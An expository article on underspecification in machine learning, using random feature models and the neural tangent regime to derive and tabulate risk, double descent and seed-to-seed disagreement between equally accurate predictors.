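# Random feature models and the neural tangent regime as a test case for underspecification

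## What is underspecification, and what is a random feature model?

A machine-learning training procedure is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that score equally well on the usual test. Those predictors may still behave very differently on other data. The standard account is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), which first appeared in 2020. Most of the paper reports experiments on deep networks for images, language and medicine. It also mathematically analyzes a much simpler network, the random feature model, in which the disagreement between equally good predictors has a formula.

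The definition rests on how practitioners normally check a model. A procedure starts from n training examples, each an input x with a label y, and returns a function f that predicts labels from inputs. In a held-out evaluation, the practitioner sets aside further examples from the same source, keeps them out of training, and measures the average error of f on them. With squared error, this average estimates the in-distribution risk

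R(f) = E[(f(x) − y)²],

where the expectation E runs over fresh examples from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "ML pipeline" for the whole sequence, training and validation together.

R is a single number, averaged over a single distribution. Two functions can share the same R because they make different mistakes of the same total size, or because they differ only on inputs that the training distribution rarely or never produces. People who deploy a model usually want more from it than a low R: that it copes with a new camera, say, or treats groups of patients alike. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as the gap between such requirements and the ones that the procedure actually enforces. Arbitrary choices fill the gap. The main one here is the seed, meaning the random choices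 of one training run and above all its random initial weights, though the order of the data and even the hardware can matter too. (Their experiments on deep networks mostly consisted of changing the seed and nothing else.)

The term has since spread to applied work. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, uses it for the variation between random seeds among models with similar validation accuracy, and calculates how much more evidence this variation makes necessary to claim that one model is better than another.

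### Structural failure

A model can also fail on new data because the best in-distribution predictor must rely on a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural. For example, dermatologists often draw on the skin beside a lesion that worries them, so surgical ink tends to accompany malignancy in clinical photographs. A classifier that uses the ink will do better on held-out photographs from the same clinics than one that ignores it.

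A toy version shows the difference. Let x₁ be a noisy measurement of the lesion and let x₂, the ink, match the label exactly. Among predictors of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, only the weights (0, 1) have zero risk. With enough data, every run reaches these weights whatever its seed, so every run fails in the same way in a hospital that uses no ink.

So retraining with a new seed can expose underspecification but not structural failure, where the runs all make the same errors. Fixing a structural failure requires giving up held-out accuracy or changing the data. An underspecified procedure could have returned a predictor that behaves well on both the old and new data without worsening R, but nothing in the procedure ensured that it would.

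### An example with two weights

The simplest underspecified problem is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. Take a predictor f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one training example, the input (1, 1) with label 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it perfectly, including (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (3, 3) | Output at (1, −1) | w₁² + w₂² |
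|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the training distribution produces only multiples of (1, 1). The three predictors then give the same output on every such input, so they have the same R, and no amount of held-out data from this distribution will distinguish them. On the input (1, −1), which is orthogonal to all the training data, they give 2, −2 and 0.

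Every solution has the form (1 + t, 1 − t) for some number t. Its output at (1, −1) is 2t, which can be any number, and its sum of squares is 2 + 2t². That sum is smallest at t = 0, so (1, 1) is the minimum-norm interpolant, which means it has the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit the training data exactly.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches this solution if it starts from zero. It repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², each step subtracts the same amount, η(w₁ + w₂ − 2), from both weights, where η is the step size. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore never changes. The training example determines only the sum of the weights, so the solution that training reaches depends on the starting point. From (0, 0) with η = ¼, both weights go through ½, ¾ and ⅞ on their way to 1.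 From (1, −1), the difference stays at 2 and training ends at (2, 0).

The same argument works for any linear model. Each gradient step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay a weighted sum of them. Only one exact fit has that form. Any other exact fit equals this one plus a component at right angles to all the training inputs, which makes the weight vector longer without changing the training predictions.

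The equation w₁ + w₂ = 2 has infinitely many solutions, but gradient descent started from zero always returns (1, 1). Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models for one data set the Rashomon effect, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats it as a neighbouring idea to underspecification. Underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues define it, concerns which of those models a given procedure can return. A rule such as "take the smallest weights" can reduce these to a single model, but it adds no evidence about the right output at (1, −1), so the answer 0 comes from the rule.

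### The random feature model

If gradient descent from zero always picks the same solution, the two-weight model cannot show how a seed matters. The random feature model can. It is a neural network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = θ·σ(Wx) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + … + θ_Nσ(w_N·x).

From here on, w_j is a vector of d weights, one for each coordinate of the input x, and W is the matrix whose N rows are these vectors. Each hidden neuron j computes the inner product of w_j and x, then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, such as the rectifier σ(u) = max(0, u). The resulting N numbers are the random features of x. The entries of W are drawn at random before training and then stay fixed. Training adjusts only θ, the N output weights.

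The model has two origins. In the mid-1990s, Radford Neal studied networks whose weights are all random, using them to express beliefs about an unknown function before seeing data. The output of such a network is a sum of N independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows, provided that the output weights shrink like 1/√N. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian. Neal (2022) points out in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* that individual hidden neurons have no importance in this limit. Neal's argument showed that the limit exists but did not give its covariances. Williams derived them in *Computing with infinite networks* for particular choices of σ and of the weight distribution, which made it possible to predict with an infinite network directly.

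The other line began as a way to speed up kernel machines, which were among the strongest general-purpose learners of the 2000s. Kernel machines compare every training example with every other, so training on half a million examples could take days. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), replaced the comparisons with a modest number of random features followed by ordinary linear fitting. One version of their method uses cosines of random projections of the input, which makes it a one-hidden-layer network with σ = cos. Another version, which uses random grids, matched the 2.2% error of an exact kernel machine on a forest-cover data set with 522,000 examples, and took 25 minutes instead of 44 hours.

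Their follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), describes a method that drops the kernel but still draws the hidden layer at random, then fits the output weights. The method needed more features than AdaBoost, which selects its features carefully, to reach the same accuracy, but it was between ten and a thousand times faster. The paper opens with an old joke about a student who wires a neural network at random so that it will have no preconceptions. His teacher shuts his eyes and explains that this will make the room empty. The point is that a randomly wired network does have preconceptions, but nobody has looked at what they are.

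### Fitting the output weights

Once W is fixed, the model is linear in θ, and everything in the two-weight example applies with the N random features in place of x₁ and x₂. Collect the features of the n training inputs in a table Z with n rows and N columns, and the labels in a vector y. Ridge regression chooses the θ that minimises

‖y − Zθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²,

the squared training error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The number λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. There is exactly one minimiser, and it has a formula:

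θ = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix. If N is at least n and no row of Z is a combination of the others, then letting λ shrink to zero gives the minimum-norm interpolant. In the two-weight example the formula gives both weights the value 2/(2 + λ), which is 1 at λ = 0 and ½ at λ = 2.

Gradient descent also reached this value of ½ after its first step. The two match because gradient descent and ridge regression are related. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, note that gradient descent from zero, with infinitely small steps, ends at the limit of the ridge solution as λ goes to zero, and that stopping it early corresponds to some positive λ. A result about ridge regression is therefore also informative about networks whose last layer is trained by ordinary gradient descent.

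The formula has a second use. Written out for a new input x, the prediction depends on the random features only through their inner products, that is, through the function

K_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_j σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x′).

K_N is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The fitted model is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the n training inputs, and the kernel, the labels and λ determine the weights in that sum. W therefore influences the predictions only through K_N. Because K_N is an average over N independent random neurons, its value for any fixed pair of inputs approaches the expected value K(x, x′) as N grows, with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√N. Rahimi and Recht's shortcut used this to replace K, the kernel they wanted, with K_N, a random approximation that takes less computation.

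D'Amour and colleagues chose the random feature model because it has more trained weights than training examples, as modern networks often do, is nonlinear in its input, and has a formula for its fit. Ordinary linear regression has a formula too, but as Mei and Montanari observe, its number of weights is tied to the dimension of the input, so making the model larger also changes the problem. In the random feature model, the number of weights N can be chosen freely, so one can hold the data fixed, vary the overparameterisation ratio N/n, and measure the effects on accuracy and disagreement separately.

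### Two sources of multiplicity

A random feature model can give different predictions for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. First, for a fixed W with N > n, many vectors θ fit the training data exactly. Second, each new draw of W gives new features, and hence a new fitted function, even when we choose θ by the same rule every time.

Both appear in a network with two hidden neurons, the rectifier as σ, and the same training example as before, input (1, 1) with label 2. Suppose one seed gives the neurons w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Both features equal 1 at the training input, so the minimum-norm output weights are θ = (1, 1). At (1, −1), the features are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. For the same draw, θ = (2, 0) and θ = (0, 2) fit the training example equally well but give 2 and 0 at (1, −1), and the minimum-norm rule excludes them.

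Now suppose another seed draws w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (2, −1). Both features again equal 1 at the training input, so the rule again gives θ = (1, 1). But at (1, −1) the features are 1 and 3, so this network outputs 4, while the first outputs 1. The two networks agree on every multiple of (1, 1), so they have the same risk on the training distribution. Although both follow the same rule on the same data, their predictions on inputs that the data leave open depend on the draw of W.

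In their main calculations, D'Amour and colleagues study this dependence on W. They determine θ with the minimum-norm rule and treat W as the arbitrary choice. They measure disagreement between two networks fitted to the same examples with independent draws of W. They also construct a distribution shift that harms the performance of a network with one W but not that of a network with another. Averaging many random feature networks likewise averages over W.

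In the neural tangent regime, a network trains all its weights but stays close to its linear approximation around the starting point. The choice among the many exact fits for one set of features becomes important here because training normally begins from random weights. The seed therefore determines which exact fit training reaches, just as the start (1, −1) led to (2, 0) above. In deep networks of ordinary size, the seed affects both the features and the choice among exact fits, and an experiment that only changes the seed cannot separate the two effects.

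How much the draw of W matters depends on N, as the rectifier example shows. If the entries of W are independent standard Gaussians, the expected kernel is 1 between (1, 1) and itself, and 1/π between (1, 1) and (1, −1). As N grows, the output at (1, −1) therefore approaches 2/π, about 0.64, for practically every seed, whereas the two small networks gave 1 and 4. But this network fits only one training example. With n examples, the prediction depends on the inverse of an n × n matrix of kernel values, each slightly different from its expected value, and when n grows in proportion to N, those errors need not cancel.

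## What does "infinitely wide" mean, and why can the model be solved?

A network can become infinitely wide in two ways. In the kernel limit, the number of neurons N grows without bound while the training data stay the same, and the disagreement between models trained from different seeds disappears. In the proportional limit, N, the number of examples n and the input dimension d all grow together at fixed ratios, and the seed still affects the model's predictions. The main text of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour and colleagues, places the random feature model in the "theoretical infinitely wide limit", a phrase that often means the kernel limit, but the calculations in its appendix use the proportional limit.

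### Two ways to grow

The draw of W affects the predictions only through the random kernel K_N, whose values approach their means as N grows. For a fixed set of n examples, if the mean n × n kernel matrix is invertible, the inverse of the random kernel matrix also converges, so in the limit every seed gives the same predictor, that of the mean kernel K.

In the proportional limit each entry still approaches its mean, but the matrix keeps growing and the small errors add up. Suppose, for simplicity, that the features are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The mean kernel matrix is then the identity, whose eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain special directions) all equal 1. For n = 10,000 and N = 20,000, a typical off-diagonal entry of the random matrix is only 0.007 away from its mean, but the eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The Marchenko–Pastur law,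 a classical result of random matrix theory, puts the ends of this range at (1 − √(n/N))² and (1 + √(n/N))². Doubling both n and N makes every entry more accurate but doesn't change the range. The range narrows only when N/n increases, and at N = 100n it runs from 0.81 to 1.21.

The fitted predictor uses the inverse of this matrix, so an eigenvalue of 0.09 becomes a factor of about 11, in a direction that changes with every draw of W.

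The kernel limit can also be taken by sending N/n to infinity after the proportional limit. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) uses this form to recover known formulas for linear regression, which works because the random kernel concentrates around its mean as the number of features grows. Mei and Montanari point out that N is then larger than any constant multiple of d, but not infinite for a given d. Models with different seeds also agree in this form of the limit.

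Between the extremes, part of the effect of a finite width looks like extra regularisation. According to *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020), N random features with ridge penalty λ behave on average like the exact kernel method with a larger penalty λ̃, which satisfies

Σ_i k_i/(k_i + λ̃) = N(1 − λ/λ̃),

where the k_i are the n eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The left side counts roughly how many directions the fit can use, and it can exceed neither n nor N. If N grows with n fixed, the left side stays bounded, so λ/λ̃ must approach 1 and the extra penalty disappears. The formula describes the average over draws of W. It leaves out the scatter around that average, which is what underspecification is about.

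### How many neurons match the kernel?

People who use random features to save computation need far fewer than n of them. *Random feature approximation for general spectral methods* (2025) proves that about √n·log n features are enough to preserve the kernel method's optimal learning rate, which is the fastest guaranteed decline in error as n grows. Earlier sharp results of this kind covered only ridge regression, and the new proof extends them to gradient descent and its accelerated variants. *Random Features for Operator-Valued Kernels* (2026) includes a numerical check with 5,000 training examples and 50 runs per setting. For a fixed number of gradient steps, the test error stopped improving once N passed a threshold of order √n·(d + 2). That expression is about 1,100 for SUSY, a particle-physics data set from which the experiment used 14 input variables.

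*On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (Wang, 2026) relaxes the assumptions about the target and the noise. Earlier theory for targets outside the kernel's own function space required roughly 2r + γ ≥ 1, where r measures how smooth the target is and γ how many directions the kernel effectively uses. Wang replaces the 1 with a kernel-dependent number α₀ between γ and 1, which in the best case allows every r between 0 and 1. The noise may also have heavy tails, in which case n must be somewhat larger but the required number of features stays about the same.

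In these theorems √n features can be enough, although the eigenvalue calculation above required N much larger than n, because they hold d fixed and tune a positive penalty (or a stopping time) to n, which overrides the smallest eigenvalues. The theorems also compare the errors of the learned functions, not the functions themselves. If two networks each have mean squared error e relative to the true function, the mean squared difference between them is at most 4e. Their disagreement vanishes as the error vanishes, but it can remain a constant fraction of the error. Matching the kernel's learning rate is therefore weak evidence that two seeds have found the same function.

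### Splitting the activation function

Mei and Montanari solved the model in the proportional limit for deliberately featureless data. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, the rows of W are uniform on the unit sphere, and the label is a linear function β·x, possibly with noise. (They also allow a random nonlinear part in the target, but the model cannot learn it at these sizes, and it acts like additional noise.)

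On a sphere in many dimensions, w·x is very nearly a standard Gaussian variable G. This makes it possible to split σ into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

σ(u) = μ₀ + μ₁u + μ*r(u),

with μ₀ = E[σ(G)], μ₁ = E[Gσ(G)] and μ*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁². The remainder r(G) has mean 0 and variance 1, and it has no correlation with G.

For the rectifier σ(u) = max(0, u), the constants are easy to compute. The product Gσ(G) equals G² when G is positive and 0 otherwise, so μ₁ is half of E[G²], or 1/2. The same argument gives E[σ(G)²] = 1/2. The mean is μ₀ = 1/√(2π), about 0.40. Hence

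μ*² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091, and μ₁²/μ*² ≈ 2.75.

The linear part of a rectifier neuron thus has 2.75 times as much variance as the remainder. Mei and Montanari define ζ as μ₁²/μ*² (2.75 here) in their introduction but as μ₁/μ* (1.66) in their main section. The formulas contain ζ² and are correct only with ζ = 1.66. D'Amour and colleagues use μ₁/μ* throughout, and so does everything below.

The split becomes useful when independent noise takes the place of the remainder. Neuron j then returns

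μ₀ + μ₁(w_j·x) + μ*g_j,

where the g_j are independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh for every input. This looks reckless, since r(w_j·x) is a deterministic function of x. What matters is how strongly different neurons correlate. The linear parts of neurons j and l have correlation w_j·w_l, typically of size 1/√d, and over N neurons that adds up to something substantial. The remainders have no linear component, so their correlation begins with the square of w_j·w_l, of size 1/d. Mei and Montanari offer this as a heuristic reason why the remainders should behave as if independent. The name for the general principle is Gaussian equivalence.

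After the replacement, a random feature network is a linear regression on N noisy linear measurements of x. Its risk has a short form, if we leave aside a constant term that training drives towards zero:

R = ‖β − μ₁Wᵀθ‖² + μ*²‖θ‖².

The vector μ₁Wᵀθ holds the linear coefficients that the network has effectively learned, and the first term measures how far they are from β. The second term is the error that the noise adds, because the network used the noise to fit the training labels and the noise is different for every new input.

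The replacement also explains how a network can fit its training data exactly without ruining its predictions. For N much larger than n, the kernel matrix has entries close to μ₀² + μ₁²(x_i·x_k)/d, plus μ*² on the diagonal. A ridge penalty also adds a constant to the diagonal, so a very wide network with λ = 0 acts like ridge regression on the raw inputs with a built-in penalty. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation.

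### From the split to a formula

Computing R still requires Wᵀθ and ‖θ‖², which both depend on the inverse of a large random matrix. Mei and Montanari choose θ by minimising the mean squared training error plus (Nλ/d)‖θ‖². Substituting the solution into R leaves a few traces (sums of diagonal entries) of matrix products that involve this inverse. The direction of β drops out because the distributions of the inputs and of the rows of W are the same in every direction.

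The traces all follow from one matrix with N + n rows, one for each neuron and one for each training example. More exactly, they are derivatives of the logarithm of its determinant, and that logarithm follows from the average diagonal entries of an inverse. A leave-one-out argument supplies these averages. Take out a single neuron. The diagonal entry that belongs to it depends on the rest of the matrix through a sum of very many terms, which is practically equal to its average. But the rest of the matrix is the same kind of object with one neuron fewer, so its averages are practically those of the whole. The unknown average therefore appears on both sides of an equation. Taking out a training example gives another equation of the same kind. With ψ₁ = N/d and ψ₂ = n/d, the two are

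ν₁ = ψ₁ / (−ξ − ν₂ − ζ²ν₂/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)),

ν₂ = ψ₂ / (−ξ − ν₁ − ζ²ν₁/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)).

Here ν₁ and ν₂ are the rescaled averages for neurons and for examples, and ξ = i√(ψ₁ψ₂λ)/μ* contains the penalty λ, where i is the imaginary unit. These are fixed-point equations, so the correct values of ν₁ and ν₂ reproduce themselves when substituted into the right-hand side. Solving the model now requires finding these two numbers instead of analyzing a random matrix with millions of entries.

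The risk then depends on ν₁ and ν₂ only through their product χ. For label noise of variance τ², and with the error measured against the noise-free target,

R → ‖β‖²·B + τ²·V,

where B and V are ratios of polynomials in χ, ζ², ψ₁ and ψ₂. As λ goes to zero, the fixed-point equations collapse into one quadratic equation,

ζ²χ² + (ψζ² − ζ² − 1)χ − ψ = 0,

in which ψ is the smaller of ψ₁ and ψ₂ and χ is the negative root. For the rectifier and n = 3d, that root is about −2.14. Inserting it into B gives, for a noise-free target and N > n,

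R ≈ 0.0278·‖β‖²·(N/d + 12.7)/(N/d − 3).

### Double descent

For N < n the same procedure applies with ψ = N/d. The whole curve for this example, with ‖β‖ = 1 and a vanishing penalty, looks like this:

| N/n | Limiting risk R |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.62 |
| 2/3 | 0.68 |
| 1 | infinite |
| 3/2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.044 |
| far above 1 | 0.028 |

The risk falls, climbs to a peak at N = n, and falls again, a shape statisticians call double descent. The part to the left of the peak is the U-shaped curve from textbooks, which advise choosing a model near the bottom of the U. In this example, a network with one and a half times as many neurons as training examples already has lower risk than the best network to the left of the peak.

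At N = n there are as many weights as examples, so usually exactly one θ fits the data. The feature matrix is square and some of its singular values are close to zero, so the fit requires enormous weights, which make the term μ*²‖θ‖² very large. With more neurons there are many exact fits, and the minimum-norm rule can select one with small weights. Mei and Montanari also computed the norm and found that ‖θ‖², scaled by N/d, rises up to N = n, then falls and levels off. A positive λ lowers the peak, and choosing the best λ for each width removes it. When the noise is weak enough, though, the best λ for a very wide network is zero.

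Mei and Montanari prove that in the limit of vanishing penalty, both B and V are infinite at N = n and strictly decrease as N grows beyond n. In simpler models of linear regression, only the noise term V has this peak. B and V are usually called bias and variance, but those names can mislead here. Mei and Montanari average over the label noise alone, so the error of a network trained on noise-free labels counts entirely as bias, including any part that would change with a different W.

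The formulas fit simulations of modest size. With the rectifier and n/d = 3, simulated risks averaged over 20 runs closely follow the predicted curves for λ = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 10⁻³. Mei and Montanari also simulated the version with Gaussian noise in place of the remainder, at d = 100 and n = 300, and its risk followed the same curve.

The peak can also arise without such smooth data. In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, Sous and Winer (2026) derive one for inputs whose coordinates are mostly zero, where some informative coordinates may never appear in the training set. Their features are linear, however, and they note that current Gaussian-equivalence methods cannot handle nonlinear features on such inputs.

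### What is proved

Mei and Montanari prove the formula for R directly for the nonlinear features, without using the Gaussian replacement. They hold the penalty λ fixed at a positive value while N, n and d grow. They noticed the equivalence when they examined their proof, and state it as a separate theorem, omitting the nearly identical proof.

The results in the table above do not quite cover the minimum-norm interpolant, which D'Amour and colleagues study. This interpolant is the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero at a fixed size, so finding its risk in large networks means sending λ to zero first and then letting the sizes grow. The table takes these limits in the opposite order. The order can matter in principle. For example, 1/(1 + λd) tends to 1 if λ vanishes first and to 0 if d grows first. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the order does not affect the risk, but leave the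 proof to future work. There is good reason to believe the conjecture when N and n differ by a fixed factor, because the nonzero eigenvalues in the Gaussian version then stay bounded away from zero, so a tiny penalty hardly changes the fit.

Related results support the conjecture. *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022) proves a result for λ = 0 in overparameterised linear regression. It bounds the formula's error at a small positive λ, then shows that lowering λ to zero changes both the true risk and the formula's value very little. In *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026), the penalty λ may shrink as n grows. One of its bounds, on the gap between the average fitted weights and their predicted value, is proportional to 1/(λ⁴√n). This bound goes to zero only if λ shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/8), so it does not cover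 λ = 0.

Gaussian equivalence is better established now than it was in 2020. According to *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), Hu and Lu proved in 2023 that, under suitable assumptions, nonlinear random features and Gaussian features with the same covariance have the same training and test errors in the proportional limit. A proof also exists for ridge regression with several random layers in a row, when the target is built on the same intermediate layers as the learner. Equivalence for more general architectures is still a conjecture.

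*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the equivalence can fail. N and n grow like d² instead of d, which gives the network enough capacity to learn quadratic functions. If the target is a quadratic function of a single direction in the input, the fitted network contains a multiple of G² − 1, where G is the input's component in that direction. This term does not become Gaussian however large d is, but its mean and covariances still match those of the Gaussian version. Squared error depends only on the mean and covariances, so the prediction holds if both training and testing use squared error, and fails if either uses another loss. Wen and colleagues fix this by adding a few non-Gaussian features to the Gaussian ones. The problem does not affect the risks in this section, which concern squared error with N and n proportional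 to d.

Other recent work loosens the assumption about the inputs. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) takes Gaussian inputs and trains on the slopes of the target as well as its values. Both the network and its slopes again behave like noisy linear functions. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) requires only that quadratic expressions xᵀAx are rarely far from their mean, and it allows infinitely many dimensions if the total variance is finite. The variances may then differ widely between directions, as they do in real data. Much of this theory therefore doesn't need inputs that are uniform on the sphere, but a formula for the risk on less regular data would depend on the variance in every direction, whereas the present one needs only N/d and n/d.

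### Why every seed has the same risk

The limiting formula for R depends on the two ratios, the penalty, the noise level, the length of β and the constants of σ, but not on W. Mei and Montanari prove that the gap between the actual risk and the formula, averaged over W, the training data and the noise, goes to zero. Draws of W with a noticeably different risk therefore become vanishingly rare, and D'Amour and colleagues conclude that for large networks the in-distribution risk is essentially the same for most choices of W.

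This is because R is built from sums over thousands of neurons and examples, and no single neuron contributes much to them. Random vectors show the same effect. If you draw two vectors of 1,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers each, both lengths will usually be within about 1 of 31.6, but the vectors will be nearly at right angles. The length depends on an average over many coordinates, so it hardly varies between draws, while the direction is different every time.

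In the short form of the risk, R depends on W and θ only through the lengths of two vectors, β − μ₁Wᵀθ and θ. The direction of the first vector, which is the error in the learned coefficients, doesn't affect R on the training distribution because the average of (e·x)² over the sphere is ‖e‖² for any vector e. Two seeds can therefore have the same R even if their learned coefficients miss β in different directions. The disagreement formula measures how much these directions differ.

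## How much do two equally accurate models disagree?

To measure how much two seeds disagree, the appendix of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* considers two networks that fit the same n examples with independent draws W₁ and W₂ of the hidden weights. It then takes the mean squared difference between their outputs on fresh inputs from the training distribution:

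S = E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²].

D'Amour and colleagues call S the sensitivity. Later work calls it shared-sample disagreement, because the two networks share their training sample and differ only in the seed. S does not involve labels, so you can estimate it by training a second network and comparing the two networks' outputs on unlabelled inputs.

The ratio S/R is more useful than S alone, because whether a value of S is large depends on the risk R. An S of 0.3 is large for networks whose risk is 0.2 but very small for networks whose risk is 10.

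### What a ratio of 2 means

Let f* be the target function, and let h₁ = f₁ − f* and h₂ = f₂ − f* be the errors of the two networks. The target cancels when we subtract one network from the other, so f₁ − f₂ = h₁ − h₂. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

S = E[h₁²] + E[h₂²] − 2E[h₁h₂] = 2R − 2E[h₁h₂],

because both networks have the same risk R, measured against the noise-free target. Hence

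S/R = 2(1 − c), with c = E[h₁h₂]/R.

In this model the errors average to zero over the inputs, so c is the correlation between the two networks' errors. If both networks make the same errors, c is 1 and S is 0. The ratio S/R is 2 if the errors are uncorrelated and 4 if they are exactly opposite.

For independent seeds, however, S/R cannot exceed 2 on average. Once the training data are fixed, h₁ and h₂ are independent draws from the same distribution of error functions. At any input x, the average of h₁(x)h₂(x) over seeds is therefore the square of the average error at x, which is never negative. If R̄ is the risk of the predictor that averages the outputs of infinitely many seeds, this gives

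S = 2(R − R̄).

Averaging over seeds would therefore remove S/2 from the risk, so R is at least S/2. Computing this lower bound on the error requires no labels. S gives no corresponding upper bound, because in a structural failure the runs agree with each other and S is close to zero, however large their common error.

### The errors are orthogonal, not the predictors

In D'Amour and colleagues' appendix derivation, h₁ and h₂ become nearly orthogonal. Their main text instead describes the prediction functions of two seeds as "nearly as orthogonal as they can be", which, read literally, would mean that the two networks' outputs are almost unrelated. The outputs of two accurate networks must resemble each other, because both approximate f*.

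The difference is large in practice. For the rectifier with a noise-free linear target, ‖β‖ = 1, three training examples per input dimension (n = 3d) and N = 2n, the calculation below gives a correlation of 0.16 between the errors of two seeds and 0.84 between their outputs. S is 0.29, but it would be about 1.8 if outputs of this size were uncorrelated.

D'Amour and colleagues plot S/R against N/n for networks with ReLU neurons, d = 40 and a noise-free linear target. They average over 50 realisations and compare the results with their limiting formula. S/R is small when N is far below n, rises quickly as neurons are added, and is near 2 over a wide range of widths.

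The values on the left are low because a network with very few neurons outputs something close to zero whatever its seed. Two such networks therefore agree, even though neither has learned f* and both have an error close to −f*.

### Changing the seed, the data or both

Two random feature networks can differ in their seed, their training data, or both. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) define three kinds of disagreement, each measured as the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs. Shared-sample disagreement is between networks with the same training data but independent hidden weights. Shared-weight disagreement is between networks with the same hidden weights W but independent training samples. Independent disagreement is between networks that share neither.

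S is the first of these. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) uses the same arrangement. It studies averages of networks that share a training set and differ only in their random features, because people usually build ensembles of deep networks this way.

Lee and colleagues use Gaussian equivalence to derive formulas for all three kinds of disagreement in the proportional limit, for Gaussian inputs and a linear target with label noise. The formulas also cover disagreement on shifted inputs, and simulations with d = 512, n = 1,024 and 300 trials closely matched the predictions for these inputs.

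### A formula for S

For N > n and a vanishing ridge penalty, a corollary in Lee and colleagues gives S on the training distribution as

S = 2κ(ω + I)(σ² + I) / (N/n − 1).

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and ω = μ*²/μ₁² = 1/ζ² is 0.363 for the rectifier. The other two quantities, κ and I, depend on each other. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, they satisfy

I = 1/(1 + κn/d) and κ = 1/(ω + I).

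In this case, the network's learned linear coefficients, averaged over seeds and training samples, are (1 − I)β, so I is the fraction of the target that the average network fails to learn. The quantity κ is a rescaled version of Mei and Montanari's χ, with κn/d = −ζ²χ.

The second equation says that κ(ω + I) = 1. That product therefore drops out of the formula, leaving

S = 2(σ² + I)/(N/n − 1).

Neither κ nor I depends on N, so the width affects the disagreement only through the denominator. The disagreement is infinite at N = n, and for very wide networks, doubling N roughly halves it. The cancellation also works when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, although I then depends on the variances in all directions.

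Label noise increases S even though both networks are trained on the same noisy labels. They have to fit that noise with different features, so their fits differ between the training points.

### A worked example

Lee and colleagues do not work out the example with the rectifier, n = 3d and no label noise, but it takes only a few lines with their corollary. Start with κ = 1, compute I, insert it into the equation for κ, and repeat. The values of κ run through 1.63, 1.88 and 1.94 and settle at about 1.97, where I ≈ 0.145. Then

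S ≈ 0.29/(N/n − 1).

The risk R is the sum of three parts: I² ≈ 0.021 from the shrinking of the coefficients, about 0.007 from the random choice of training inputs, and S/2. So R ≈ 0.028 + S/2, which matches the values from Mei and Montanari's formula for this example.

| N/n | Risk R | Disagreement S | S/R | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.83 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.68 | 0.16 |
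| 5 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 1.13 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The much longer formula in the appendix of D'Amour and colleagues also gives S ≈ 0.29 at N = 2n. Below N = n, the corollary has an additional term, and S/R is 0.55 at N = n/10 and 1.63 at N = n/2. In this example, S/R is above 1.6 when the number of neurons is between about half and about twice the number of training examples.

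The constant 0.028, which reappears at every width, is the risk in the kernel limit. D'Amour and colleagues average the learned coefficients over W while holding the training data fixed. For N > n and a vanishing penalty, the result is ridge regression on the raw inputs with the built-in penalty from the activation function, and it does not depend on N. Averaging infinitely many networks of width 2n thus gives the same linear predictor as one extremely wide network. R̄ is therefore the kernel risk, and S is twice the amount by which a single network's risk exceeds it.

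*Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) points out that a random kernel with the right mean can still produce worse predictors, because the fit depends nonlinearly on the kernel.

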